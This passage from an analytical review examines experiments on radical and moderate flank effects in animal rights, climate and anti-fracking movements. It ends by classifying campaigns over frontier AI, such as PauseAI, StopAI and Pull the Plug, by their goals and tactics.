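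Simpson and colleagues also registered their plans for the climate experiment in advance. Because earlier findings conflicted, they registered opposing hypotheses for both goals and tactics, one that a radical flank would help moderates and one that it would hurt them. Registration limited their freedom to choose a favorable analysis afterwards, but they had not predicted in it that tactics would matter more than goals.

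### Effects on the moderate group

The table below gives the average ratings of the moderate group. Identification means how close people feel to the group. The animal rights experiment used 7-point scales, and the climate experiment used 100-point scales.

| Version of the flank | Identification (animals) | Support (animals) | Identification (climate) | Support (climate) | Willingness to act (climate) |
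|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate goals | 3.89 | 4.90 | 52.55 | 68.44 | 48.62 |
| Moderate tactics, radical goals | 4.28 | 5.12 | 55.01 | 70.19 | 49.14 |
| Radical tactics, moderate goals | 4.36 | 5.32 | 58.19 | 73.52 | 53.44 |
| Radical tactics, radical goals | 4.52 | 5.17 | 59.81 | 72.80 | 52.85 |

Radical tactics by the flank raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment. They also raised identification with the moderate group in both experiments, and in the climate experiment they raised people's stated willingness to attend the group's events or sign its petitions. All of these differences were statistically significant.

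Radical goals had no significant effect on support in either experiment. In the animal rights experiment, they made people identify more with the moderate group and affected how much people thought others supported its goals. In the climate experiment, they had no significant effect on any rating of the moderate group.

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group by a small amount, about 0.14 standard deviations, in both experiments. If one person who read about radical tactics and one who read about peaceful tactics were picked at random, the first would rate the moderate group higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the flank's tactics made no difference.

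The effect did not depend on party. Republicans showed the same pattern as everyone else, from a lower starting point, although Simpson and colleagues had thought Republicans might condemn the moderates for the flank's conduct. Radical tactics also did not reduce support for the wider cause, which the researchers measured by asking about climate policy and, for example, how likely people were to eat less meat.

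### Why the flank's tactics helped

Simpson and colleagues expected contrast to work in three steps. Reading about vandalism would make the moderate group's tactics look milder, so people would identify with the group more, which would lead them to support it. They tested this with mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

The results fit the account. In the climate experiment, the perceived radicalness of the moderate group's tactics fell from 19 to 15 points when the flank used radical tactics. The full three-step chain accounted for an estimated 0.6 to 1.9 points of the 3.8-point gain in support. In the animal rights experiment, it accounted for 0.01 to 0.10 points of a 0.24-point gain. The full chain explains perhaps half of the gain at most. Some of the rest seems to have come from changes in identification that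 were unrelated to how radical the moderates' tactics looked.

Participants did not judge goals and tactics separately, either. When the climate flank used radical tactics, such as stone-throwing, the moderate group's *goals* also looked about 4 points less radical. When the flank had radical goals, such as ending fossil fuels within a year, the moderate group's goals looked only about 1 point less radical, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants may have taken the stone-throwing as a sign of what the flank wanted, or they may have formed a single impression of each group and answered every question from it.

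The climate experiment also contains a hint of assimilation. People who read about radical tactics thought that others would be more supportive of the moderate group. In the analysis, this belief accounted for 5.5 to 9.1 points of increased support, more than the entire gain. Radical tactics must therefore have reduced support by roughly 2 to 5 points in other ways, which Simpson and colleagues interpret as a partial tendency to judge the moderates by the flank's behavior. In a setting where people had less reason to think that others approved of the moderates, radical tactics might have reduced support overall.

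None of these intermediate steps is as well established as the overall effect. Simpson and colleagues controlled which text people read, but they only measured how radical the moderate group seemed and how much people identified with it. If reading about entrails on the streets simply put people in a generous mood toward whichever group came next, they would rate that group as less radical, closer to themselves and more deserving of support, and the mediation analysis would look much the same. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that support may also lead to identification, and they cite a study that followed people over time and found influence in both directions, with identification affecting support more strongly than the reverse. They had no such evidence for beliefs about what others think, and people may have assumed that others shared their own view.

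### Whether goals really made no difference

A significant effect of tactics and a nonsignificant effect of goals do not establish that the two effects differ. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points and radical goals raised it by 0.04. The difference is 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.28 if equal numbers of people read each version. In the climate experiment, the difference is 3.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.8. Neither experiment alone can rule out that radical goals help as much as radical tactics. But tactics had the larger effect in both, and if the two effects were equal, the combined results would show a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

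The averages also obscure the effect of combining radical goals with peaceful tactics, the case most relevant to a lawful flank. Among people who read about peaceful tactics, radical goals raised support for the moderate group by 0.22 points in the animal rights experiment and 1.75 points in the climate experiment. Among people who read about radical tactics, radical goals lowered that support by 0.15 and 0.72 points, respectively. Averaging these gains and losses makes goals appear to have almost no effect.

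This pattern could be chance, since it was not statistically significant in either experiment. The margins of error for the lawful flank are also about 0.28 and 3.8 points, so a lawful group with sweeping demands might not help its moderate allies at all, or might help them about as much as a group that throws stones.

#### Adjusting for how radical the texts were

The tactics texts also differed more in perceived radicalness than the goals texts did. Participants in the climate experiment rated the flank's peaceful tactics 26 out of 100 for radicalness and its violent ones 72, a gap of 46 points. They rated the 15-year phase-out 40 and the one-year ban 66, a gap of 26. In the animal rights experiment, the gaps were 3.3 points for tactics and 2.3 for goals. Tactics might have had the larger effect simply because of this larger difference in radicalness.

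A rough correction is to divide each effect by the gap in perceived radicalness that produced it. The figures below apply this correction to the published averages, weighting each version of the flank equally. They are not a significance test, and Simpson and colleagues did not make this comparison.

| Rating of the moderate group | Effect of radical tactics | Per point of radicalness | Effect of radical goals | Per point of radicalness |
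|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support (animals) | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Support (climate) | 3.8 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Identification (animals) | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Identification (climate) | 5.2 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Willingness to act (climate) | 4.3 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Radical tactics still have a much larger effect on support than radical goals. If the climate goals texts had been 46 points apart instead of 26, and the effect had grown in proportion, radical goals would have added about 0.9 points of support, compared with 3.8 for tactics. On the same assumption, radical goals would have added 3.6 points of identification, fairly close to the 5.2 that tactics added. Tactics would also have had no advantage over goals in identification in the animal rights experiment.

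The correction assumes that doubling the gap would double the effect and that a point of radicalness means the same for goals as for tactics, but neither assumption is certain. The identification result for animal rights may also be partly due to the changing names. "Americans Against Animal Cruelty" sounds almost identical to the moderate group, "People Against Cruelty to Animals", so readers who saw that name may have found it harder to tell the two groups apart than readers who saw "No Animals for Food". Simpson and colleagues think the names are unlikely to have influenced their results, but the effect of goals on identification was clear only in the experiment where the names changed.

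#### The choice of comparison

Even with a perfect correction for dose, the experiments may have understated the effect of goals, because the flank's "moderate" goals were already more radical than the moderate group's. Participants in the climate experiment rated the flank's 15-year phase-out about 18 points more radical than the moderate group's goals, but rated its peaceful tactics only about 7 points more radical than the moderate group's tactics. The test of goals therefore compared a flank whose goals were somewhat more radical than the moderates' with one whose goals were much more radical, while the test of tactics compared a flank that behaved much like the moderates with one that behaved very differently. If most of the contrast comes from the initial departure from the moderates' position, part of the effect of goals was present in every version.

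The moderate climate group also made no demand comparable to the radical flank's. It wanted to educate the public and develop good practices for particular ecosystems and communities, and it set no date for ending fossil fuels. A one-year deadline can make a 20-year deadline look cautious, but it is less clear how it would affect views of a public education program. In the survey experiments where an extreme policy made mainstream policies more popular, people were comparing one proposal with another. Simpson and colleagues gave participants a similar comparison of tactics, since both groups protested in public and only one threw stones.

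A better test would have the moderate group make a demand on the same scale as the flank's, such as a phase-out over 30 years, and have the flank demand either the same phase-out or a ban within a year.

### Other limits of the design

No participant read about the moderate group alone, so Simpson and colleagues measured the effect of having a radical companion instead of a moderate one, which is not quite the effect of having a radical flank. Support for the moderate climate group was 73 points alongside a radical group and 69 alongside a peaceful one. If support would have been 75 with no other group, the radical group hurt the moderates slightly and the peaceful one hurt them more, perhaps by making them look redundant. If it would have been 69, radical tactics helped and a peaceful companion made no difference. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

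Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues accept that this favors contrast, and that people who encountered the moderates later might be more likely to assimilate them to the flank. Answering identical questions about both groups may also have increased the contrast. Someone who has just given vandals 30 points might give the moderates 75 instead of 70 just to mark the difference. Simpson and colleagues reply that people usually keep later answers close to earlier ones, which would have made the two groups' ratings more alike. That is reasonable, but people who have just read about stone-throwing could still react the opposite way.

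The texts also describe several tactics at once. The animal rights flank blocks traffic, throws entrails and sometimes advocates violence, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of blocking traffic, or show the effect of a hunger strike. The moderates' gain is more surprising because the tactics include violence. According to Climate Matters, the 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals. It is enough for people to find the radicals' concerns understandable and to think that their actions stay within moral bounds, for example by not harming anyone. Throwing bottles at employees' cars approaches or crosses those bounds, yet the moderates still gained.

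### Later experiments

Later tests of a flank's tactics have not always found a gain for moderates. The most serious challenge to the American result is the large French experiment in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which found no evidence of a gain. Unlike the American experiments, it had a control condition. If participants were evenly divided, each group had about 1,600 people, which should have been enough to detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations easily. Most of its texts described milder conduct than stone-throwing, so the American result may depend on the severity of the tactics. It may also depend on the country or on how participants were introduced to the two groups.

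Smaller experiments are less informative. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found in *The Radical Flank* that a violent flank increased support for a nonviolent group. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated one of their two experiments with 127 Americans, who read about two groups protesting against a university's plan to offer less green food at its events. The original effect was 0.5 standard deviations, while Kane's was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.35. This is evidence against an effect as large as the original, but it is compatible with one as small as Simpson and colleagues found. Detecting an effect that small with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 people, and Kane only had enough money for 130.

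It is also unclear how much the stated support in these experiments would help a moderate group. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, point out that Simpson and colleagues measured intentions, which often differ from what people do, and that people commonly see a report about one protest with no moderate group beside it. In their own experiment, 1,907 people in Britain read a single news story about either moderate or radical climate activists. They then decided whether to give a climate charity part of the money they had just earned by counting zeros in a grid. When the story was neutral in tone, people who read about radical tactics tended to find the activists' behavior less acceptable and less effective, and people who thought so tended to give less. This result was exploratory, and because no one read about both groups, the experiment could not test whether a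 moderate group benefits from the contrast. But researchers could use the same method to test whether a radical flank makes people give money to a moderate organization, which would be closer to what Haines measured for the 1960s.

These experiments all varied the activists' conduct or the tone of the coverage, not a flank's goals. The finding that goals matter less than tactics therefore still depends on two pairs of goals that one team presented to American participants.

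### The cost to the radical group

Participants in the animal rights experiment judged the flank more harshly for radical goals than for radical tactics. Radical goals reduced average support for the flank by 1.93 points on a 7-point scale, from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics reduced it by 0.95, from 3.94 to 2.99. Identification with the flank also fell more with radical goals (1.29 points) than with radical tactics (0.81). The difference was even larger after adjusting for how radical people found the texts. Each additional point of perceived radicalness reduced support by about 0.84 points if it came from goals and 0.28 if it came from tactics. In the climate experiment, radical goals and radical tactics also strongly reduced support for the flank.

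Participants probably noticed the goals, since many withdrew their support from "No Animals for Food" when it wanted to abolish meat. Yet the radical goal made almost no difference to their support for the moderate group. If moderates gained only because people disliked the flank, radical goals should have helped them more than radical tactics did.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that a flank's tactics affect support for moderates more than its goals do because tactics are actions that have already happened, whereas groups often word their goals to make a good impression. That may be part of the explanation, but people who discounted stated goals probably wouldn't have judged the flank so harshly for them. Perhaps people use goals to decide whether to support a group and conduct to decide what kind of people activists are. A meat-eater can reject a ban on meat without changing her opinion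 of other groups, but a truck covered in entrails may remind her that other animal rights groups only sing and chant.

Radical tactics reduced support for the animal rights flank by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24, about a quarter as much. Radical goals reduced support for the flank by twice as much and barely raised support for the moderates. If support for each group counts equally, this looks like a poor trade for the movement. But a small group of committed activists may not need the public's approval, while a moderate organization that depends on members and donors does. The activists might reasonably accept a large loss of popularity for a small gain to their allies, if that gain is real.

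Simpson and colleagues advise moderates to call attention to flanks that differ from them mainly in tactics. The advice follows from their results, but it assumes that moderates can do this without seeming connected to the flank.

### Extreme words and violent acts

Deana Rohlinger's mid-2000s research on the American anti-abortion movement suggests that violence by radicals is riskier for moderates than these experiments imply. According to Chenoweth and Schock's summary, she found that other groups' extreme rhetoric could help moderates, but violence forced moderates to distance themselves. In the experiments, tactics that included violence helped moderates, and radical goals had little effect.

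The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Rohlinger wrote about rhetoric, not goals. Simpson and colleagues did not vary rhetoric separately, and their animal rights texts combined it with tactics, because advocating violence against farmers is itself rhetoric. By Chenoweth and Schock's criteria, the animal rights flank was radical in both language and methods. Extreme language could therefore have produced some of the 0.24-point gain, which would fit Rohlinger's finding.

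The moderates in the experiments were also in an unusually safe position. The researchers presented them as a separate organization with its own name and a peaceful record, and nobody suggested a connection to the flank. A real anti-abortion organization has opponents who will link it to the flank. After an attack on a clinic, reporters are likely to ask its leaders whether they condemn the attackers, and silence may look like approval. Simpson and colleagues note that opponents could weaken or even reverse the benefit to moderates by persuading the public that the two groups are closely allied. They also think that moderates who openly dissociated themselves from the flank might have gained more than the moderates in the experiments did.

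The Austrian experiment in *They're going too far* supports Rohlinger's second conclusion, about the need for distance, because moderates who endorsed the flank's actions instead of distancing themselves had no clear gain in support. The analysis also supported the chain of steps Simpson and colleagues had proposed, because moderates who distanced themselves seemed less radical and people identified with them more. But the Austrian moderates always took a position on the flank, whereas the moderate group in the American experiments said nothing about it and still gained support. Moderates may therefore not need to condemn a flank unless someone asks them about it.

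## The effect of moderates on radicals

Moderate groups can also affect the radical groups in the same movement, which is called a moderate flank effect. Like a radical flank effect, it can be positive or negative. For example, a charity that holds peaceful rallies may make activists who smash windows look worse than they would on their own. It may also make their shared cause so respectable that politicians hesitate to crack down on either group.

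The effect of moderates on radicals has no well-established name. Haines defines flank effects as the effects of radical groups on the reputation and effectiveness of moderate ones. Dasch and colleagues, whose experiments come close to measuring the reverse influence, use the phrase "moderate flank" once and otherwise write about a contrast effect on the radicals. *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*, from the University of Arkansas, defines the radical flank effect more loosely, as how outsiders view a cause that has both radical and moderate activists. That definition would cover both directions, but few researchers have studied how moderates affect radicals.

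### Why research has looked the other way

Haines began by asking how radicals affect moderates, and most later researchers studied the same question. Dillard's dissertation on the Sierra Club and the Humane Society, for instance, covers only the influence of radicals on moderates.

The effect of moderates on radicals is also harder to observe. The NAACP began in 1909 and SNCC in 1960, so a historian can compare the NAACP's income before and after SNCC appeared, but can't do the same for SNCC because it never existed without the NAACP. Radical groups also tend to leave poorer records, as Haines found when CORE would not disclose its full accounts.

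Experimenters can get around both problems, but the best-known experiments on flanks did not try to. Simpson and colleagues had participants rate the flank before reading about the moderate group, so the moderates could not have affected those ratings. Gupta's grid records whether the radicals gain or lose, but a loss may result from repression or the radicals' own mistakes rather than the moderates' actions.

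### How moderates can help or harm radicals

Contrast with moderates should usually hurt radicals. If every group in a movement breaks windows, people may conclude that this is how such campaigns work. But if one group with the same complaint protests peacefully, people can see that the others could have done so too.

Moderates can also take recruits, money and concessions that might have gone to the radicals. Some of the housewives who joined NOW after the 1970 strike might have joined a women's liberation group if NOW had not existed. Moderates may also have taken some of the outside money that SNCC and CORE lost after 1965, though a donor who disliked SNCC's new direction might have stopped giving even if there had been no Urban League to support. A concession to moderates can also reduce the radicals' membership, because it satisfies people who had backed the radicals only to get what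 was conceded.

Radicals benefit from the respectability of moderates. In the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, SHAC had a lawful, public wing and an underground wing that attacked companies. According to Faunalytics' summary of the study, SHAC's decentralized structure let it evade the police for years, until the police targeted its high-level moderate organizers. Without the public wing, the underground wing lost public support and declined. The moderates may have helped the radicals through their organizing as well as their respectability, and it is impossible to separate the two effects in this case. The arrests could also have frightened underground activists directly.

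Moderates may withdraw this protection once it starts to harm them. In *Waves of Contention*, Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015) studied relations among radical, moderate and conservative organizations within movements. When there was no state repression and the peak of activism had passed, or the authorities had made concessions, they found that the moderate and conservative organizations benefited from distancing themselves from the radicals. Radicals who rely on respectable allies could therefore lose them just as public interest is fading. They also found no benefit from strong ties to radicals before or during the peak if the state was highly repressive, so moderates who stand by radicals under those conditions may be harming themselves.

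A moderate group can even cause a radical one to form by forbidding certain tactics, since members who want to use them must give up the idea or leave. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, says StopAI began this way, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The new group is free to act as it likes, but it usually loses the old group's members, money and name. The split also sharpens the contrast between the two groups, because the people who most wanted to break the rules are now all in the new one.

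These routes can operate together, so moderates could either help or harm radicals overall. A radical group might lose half its donors to a moderate rival and still be better off if the rival's good reputation keeps the radical group's leaders out of prison.

### Measuring the effect on radicals

Comparing a peaceful movement with a mixed one can show how radicals affect moderates, because the moderates behave identically in both, but it can't show how moderates affect radicals, because the peaceful movement has no radicals. A researcher who wants to measure that effect needs a second group of participants who read about the same radical acts but not about any moderates.

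Dasch and colleagues measured how a moderate group affects views of a radical one by pairing the same violent flank with either a peaceful or a violent main group. In two experiments, one in Britain with 485 participants and one in the United States with 455, people read an invented newspaper article about two environmental groups. The article described a larger "main" group first and a smaller flank second. Both groups were peaceful in one version, both were violent in another, and only the flank was violent in the mixed version. The text about the flank was identical in the mixed and all-violent versions, so any difference in the flank's ratings had to come from the description of the main group or from chance.

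The British article was about a university that planned to offer less green food at its events. The violent flank harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. In the American article, two groups in Uintah County wanted a ban on fracking. The violent flank rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed property at a construction site.

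The researchers measured support by asking, for instance, whether people would join a group's protests or give it money. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group that people rated | Its companion | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful main group | Peaceful flank | 3.36 | 3.56 |
| Peaceful main group | Violent flank | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Violent flank | Violent main group | 2.07 | 2.70 |
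| Violent flank | Peaceful main group | 1.86 | 1.91 |

In Britain, the moderates gained 0.76 points from a violent companion, or 0.50 standard deviations. The radicals' loss of 0.21 points from a peaceful companion was not statistically significant. In the United States, the radicals lost 0.79 points from a peaceful companion, or 0.54 standard deviations, while the moderates' gain of 0.27 points from a violent companion was not significant.

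Averaged over the two experiments, the moderates' gain (0.33 standard deviations) was nearly as large as the radicals' loss (0.36). Research that measures only the effect on moderates may therefore miss half of what happens when people compare the two.

However, this loss measures how the flank was rated alongside a moderate group rather than a violent one, not rather than alone. In the American all-violent article, the main group burned two cars, which could have made the flank's vandalism look fairly ordinary. Suppose people would have rated the flank 2.3 on its own. The moderates would then have lowered its rating by about 0.4 points, and the car-burners would have raised it by about 0.4. Dasch and colleagues could not separate these two effects because they had no version with a violent group on its own.

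The American result also departs somewhat from the original plan. Dasch and colleagues had registered that they would look at each group separately, but they meant to focus on ratings of the "overall movement", which did not change. They think readers may not have known what the phrase meant, since the article described only two groups. That seems plausible, and the radicals' loss is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, a test that made this loss the main outcome from the start would be more convincing.

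### Where contrast does not explain the results

The British moderates seemed slightly more extreme beside a violent flank, at 2.32 compared with 2.08 on a 7-point scale, which is a small sign of assimilation. If contrast works by changing how extreme each group looks, they should have seemed milder. Support for them still rose, as did people's identification with the group. Readers may have thought a little worse of everyone involved but still felt closer to the people who had not hurt anybody.

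In the American experiment, participants rated the radical flank 0.31 points more extreme when it appeared alongside moderates. This change was much smaller than the falls in support for the flank (0.79 points) and identification with it (0.87 points). Extremity ratings were already around 6 out of 7, so they had little room to rise. It is also possible that a peaceful alternative changes whom people want to side with more than it changes their opinion of what the radicals did.

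Dasch and colleagues suggest that the two experiments may have come out differently because every American article said the groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, whereas the British articles mentioned no shared past. Readers of the mixed version could have inferred that the violent activists had left the peaceful ones, and blamed the violent activists for leaving. If so, radicals who leave because of a moderate group's rules may look worse than radicals who were always separate. Another possible reason is that support for the British flank started at only 2.07 on a scale that begins at 1, so it had less room to fall.

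In a further analysis, which adjusted each group's ratings for the same person's ratings of the other group, both effects appeared in both experiments. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because people who supported one group tended to support the other, and the main group was much more popular when it was peaceful. The adjustment therefore raises the rating expected for the flank in the mixed version, and any shortfall counts as a loss. Some loss would appear even if participants had rated the violent flank identically in both versions.

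### Sympathizers

Dasch and colleagues expected people who sympathized with the movement's cause to react most, reasoning that opponents would not join a protest whatever its tactics. They could test this properly only in the American experiment, because just 6.8% of the British participants scored at or below the midpoint for sympathy. The sympathy questions were about environmental problems in general, such as overconsumption, not fracking.

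Sympathizers reacted more strongly to tactics than less sympathetic people did. When the main group was peaceful, sympathizers' support for the flank was 2.18 points lower if the flank was violent than if it was peaceful. Among less sympathetic people, the difference was 1.16 points. Sympathizers also supported the moderates about half a point more when the flank was violent, while less sympathetic people did not.

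The evidence is less clear on whether moderates harm radicals more among sympathizers. The presence of a peaceful group lowered support for the violent flank by 0.88 points among sympathizers and 0.45 among others, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The less sympathetic participants also had little support to withdraw, as the published coefficients imply that their rating of the flank fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale. For identification, the difference between the two groups was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

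If the pattern is real, the averages understate how much it matters to radicals. A radical group draws its members and donors from people who already care about the cause, and those may be the people a moderate rival can most easily win over.

### The replication attempt

Kane's replication found no gain for moderates, but it does not test the effect of moderates on radicals. Kane left out the all-violent article to make the most of a small sample, so the study has no comparison for the radicals.

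Kane first planned to repeat the American experiment. In his plan of October 2025, he calculated that he would need 615 people in each group to detect its small effect on moderates, far more than he expected to afford. He repeated the British experiment instead, because 128 people should have been enough to detect an effect as large as the original one. By a similar calculation, about 110 people would have been enough to check the American radicals' loss, if it is really as large as 0.54 standard deviations. Published effects often shrink when studies are repeated, so a careful replication would need more people.

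For the moderates, Kane's result deserves some weight, though less than either original experiment. The average gain across the three estimates, weighted by the number of people in the relevant comparisons, is about 0.28 standard deviations, down from 0.33 without Kane. The three results differ somewhat more than chance would usually produce. Kane suggests differences between the samples as one explanation. He also noticed that most participants ticked only one action in the comprehension check, which asked for all that applied, so some may not have read the article closely.

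No comparable replication has tested the effect on radicals. The claim that moderates reduce support for radicals depends on two experiments, one with a clear result and the other with a small, uncertain effect in the same direction.

### Moderates as a substitute

Both experiments varied only the groups' tactics. Both American groups wanted fracking banned, and both British groups objected to the university's decision. A reader who wanted a ban but disliked riots could therefore support the peaceful group without compromising on the ban. Supporting moderates who want less than the radicals would require compromising on goals, which suggests that these moderates should take fewer of the radicals' supporters.

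Suppose a sympathizer values a ban on fracking at 10 and stricter safety rules at 4, and subtracts 5 from the value of any group that vandalizes property. A group that vandalizes drilling sites to get a ban is worth 5 to her. She would leave it for a peaceful group that also wants a ban, which is worth 10, but not for a peaceful group that wants only the safety rules, which is worth 4.

A sympathizer generally prefers the moderates when she dislikes the radicals' tactics more than she values what the moderates leave out of their demand. If the two groups have the same goal, any dislike of the tactics is enough. If the radicals campaign lawfully and she does not object to their conduct, moderates who want less cannot attract her. By this reasoning, a disruptive group with the same demand as the moderates is most likely to lose sympathizers, and a lawful group with a much larger demand is least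 likely to.

Nobody has tested the half of this prediction that concerns goals. The prediction does fit the women who avoided NOW as "reformist", since they wanted a revolution and NOW's moderate tactics did not attract them.

The prediction applies only to people who want the larger demand. Some of a radical group's supporters may have joined because it was the only group working on the issue and would have been happy with less, so moderates with a smaller demand could easily win them over. In the American animal rights experiment, a radical goal reduced support for the flank about twice as much as radical tactics did. Many people might therefore welcome a less ambitious alternative, though most of them would probably never have given the radicals much.

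People can also support both groups. In Dasch and colleagues' experiments, participants could rate both highly without giving anything up, and those who supported one group more strongly tended to support the other more strongly too. Someone with $50 to give, or one free evening a week, has to choose. Competition for money and time could therefore be stronger in real life than in a survey.

A direct test would describe the same violent flank to three sets of participants. The first set would also read about a peaceful group with the same demand, the second about a peaceful group with a smaller demand, and the third about no other group. If the prediction is right, sympathizers who want the larger demand should stop supporting the flank mainly in the first set. Comparison with the third set would also show how much of the flank's loss of support in the American experiment came from the moderates.

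### The relative size of the flank

All of Dasch and colleagues' articles presented the radicals as a minority of the movement. Moderates may affect a radical flank differently when the two groups are the same size.

*Strength in Weakness* argues that weak flanks help a movement and strong ones hurt it, and that the center can plausibly deny responsibility only for a weak flank. A weak flank can also change the situation without attracting much notice. Once settlers have put up an outpost, for example, they no longer have to make a government give them land, only discourage it from removing them, which is presumably easier.

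The conference paper tests this on the Israeli settlement movement in the West Bank, using interviews and data on settlements, outposts and "price-tag" attacks, in which settlers burned mosques and destroyed property. The movement's radical flanks are Gush Emunim and the Hilltop Youth. The paper classes the flank as weak in 1967–1983 and since 1997, and finds that the flank helped expand Israeli control of territory in both periods. The flank was strong in 1990–1996, when the settlers' reputation, electoral prospects and geographical spread all suffered.

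Studying one movement over time holds many factors constant, but it leaves only three periods to compare, and only one with a strong radical flank. That period also included the 1993 Oslo Accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which could have hurt the settlers regardless of the size of their radical wing. The study also measures the success of the whole movement, which does not show whether the center strengthened or weakened the radicals.

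A large, respectable center can protect a small radical flank, but a small flank is easy to treat as an aberration and has few supporters to spare if the center starts to attract them. A large flank loses this protection because the center cannot plausibly deny responsibility for it and so has more reason to break with it. However, a large flank may suffer less from contrast with the center, since people who see half a movement rioting are less likely to regard the rioters as the exception.

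## Goals and tactics in campaigns over frontier AI

Campaigns over frontier AI are small and recent, but they already include every combination of limited and far-reaching goals with lawful and disruptive tactics. The groups are hard to classify because many of them use similar words for very different demands. Which demands sound radical also changed during 2026.

### Pacing, a pause and a ban

People who want to slow AI down make at least three kinds of demand. *Pacing* means companies keep developing frontier AI, but more slowly or with more checks. A *conditional pause* stops some of the work if, or until, a condition is met. A *permanent ban* stops it with no condition for resuming.

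A campaign can ask a company to pause only if its rivals do too. Thubron (2025), in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*, reports that the former AI safety researcher Michaël Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped.

A demand can also set conditions for ending a pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be safe. The prohibition would start at once and might never end. Both demands are conditional, but this one goes much further than Trazzi's.

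Demands differ in scope as well as duration. In November 2026 protesters in San Francisco called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Such a ban might be permanent, but human researchers could still build more powerful models. A temporary pause on all frontier training would stop more work while it lasted.

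The group StopAI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more capable than any one human in every domain. As of September 2025, its proposal also called for governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The proposal would dissolve the companies devoted to building such models and ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A new federal agency would protect the public from AI, and its members would have to believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

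StopAI's limit on computing power goes further, perhaps by mistake. StopAI would first ban neural networks trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly the total for GPT-4, and then lower the cap to 10¹². It compares the lower figure to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson's figure is in operations per second, while the cap applies to the total used in training. An ordinary laptop can carry out 10¹² operations in a few seconds, so the cap would rule out nearly every neural network now in use. It would therefore leave little room for the specialized tools that StopAI says it wants to allow.

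| Demand | What would stop | When it would start or end |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing completely | No fixed dates |
| Trazzi's conditional pause | DeepMind's release of frontier models | Starts if the other laboratories stop too |
| PauseAI's pause | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Temporary |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI building its own successors | No agreed end |
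| Prohibition on superintelligence | Development of AI that far surpasses humans | Ends with scientific consensus and public support |
| StopAI's ban | General-purpose AI, including existing models | Never ends |

### The groups on the grid

The table below classifies four organizations by their demands and tactics. "More limited" means limited compared with the other groups here. A company that opposes any slowdown might consider all four demands radical.

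| | Conventional or lawful tactics | Disruptive or unlawful tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **More limited goals** | PauseAI marches for a temporary pause | Pull the Plug interrupts industry events and wants citizens' assemblies on AI |
| **Far-reaching goals** | The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence | StopAI blocks the doors of AI companies and wants a permanent ban |

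PauseAI is the easiest group to classify. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, and it does not let members take part in illegal activity. When it marched through London in February 2026, it asked the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation (PauseAI, 2026). A public statement of support is a much smaller request than the pause itself.

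A similar march in San Francisco the next month shows how easily news coverage can exaggerate such a demand. Nearly 200 people asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to commit publicly to pausing AI development. Futurism reported this request, but its opening sentence described the march as a call for "a complete stop to AI development". The name of the organizers' group, Stop the AI Race, may have encouraged that reading. Someone who read only the first sentence could have confused the marchers' demand with StopAI's.

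Pull the Plug began in Britain at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how companies develop AI. On Extinction Rebellion UK's page *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), Pull the Plug says it aims to give ordinary people "a real say in how AI is used in our lives".

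This demand is about who decides, so it is hard to place on a scale of how much AI development should stop. An assembly could vote for a ban, a few safety rules or more data centers. Making the assemblies' decisions binding on companies and legislators would greatly change how democracies make policy, even if the assemblies chose mild rules. The group belongs in the top row only when the comparison is about limits on AI itself.

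Pull the Plug's methods are easier to classify. A Guardian report from October 2026, which the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva republished, describes its activists interrupting a London dinner for the AI industry. They unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia", the chip maker, until someone wrestled them out of the room. Few people who saw the video on Instagram would have guessed that the group's main demand was for citizens' assemblies, because its name and slogan both suggest shutting AI down.

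Advocates of a long halt who only write and lobby are in the bottom-left cell. ControlAI uses similar methods. It has persuaded British members of Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, rather than holding demonstrations. These campaigners cause no disruption, so any flank effect they have probably comes from their demands, arguments or language.

### Hunger strikes with different demands

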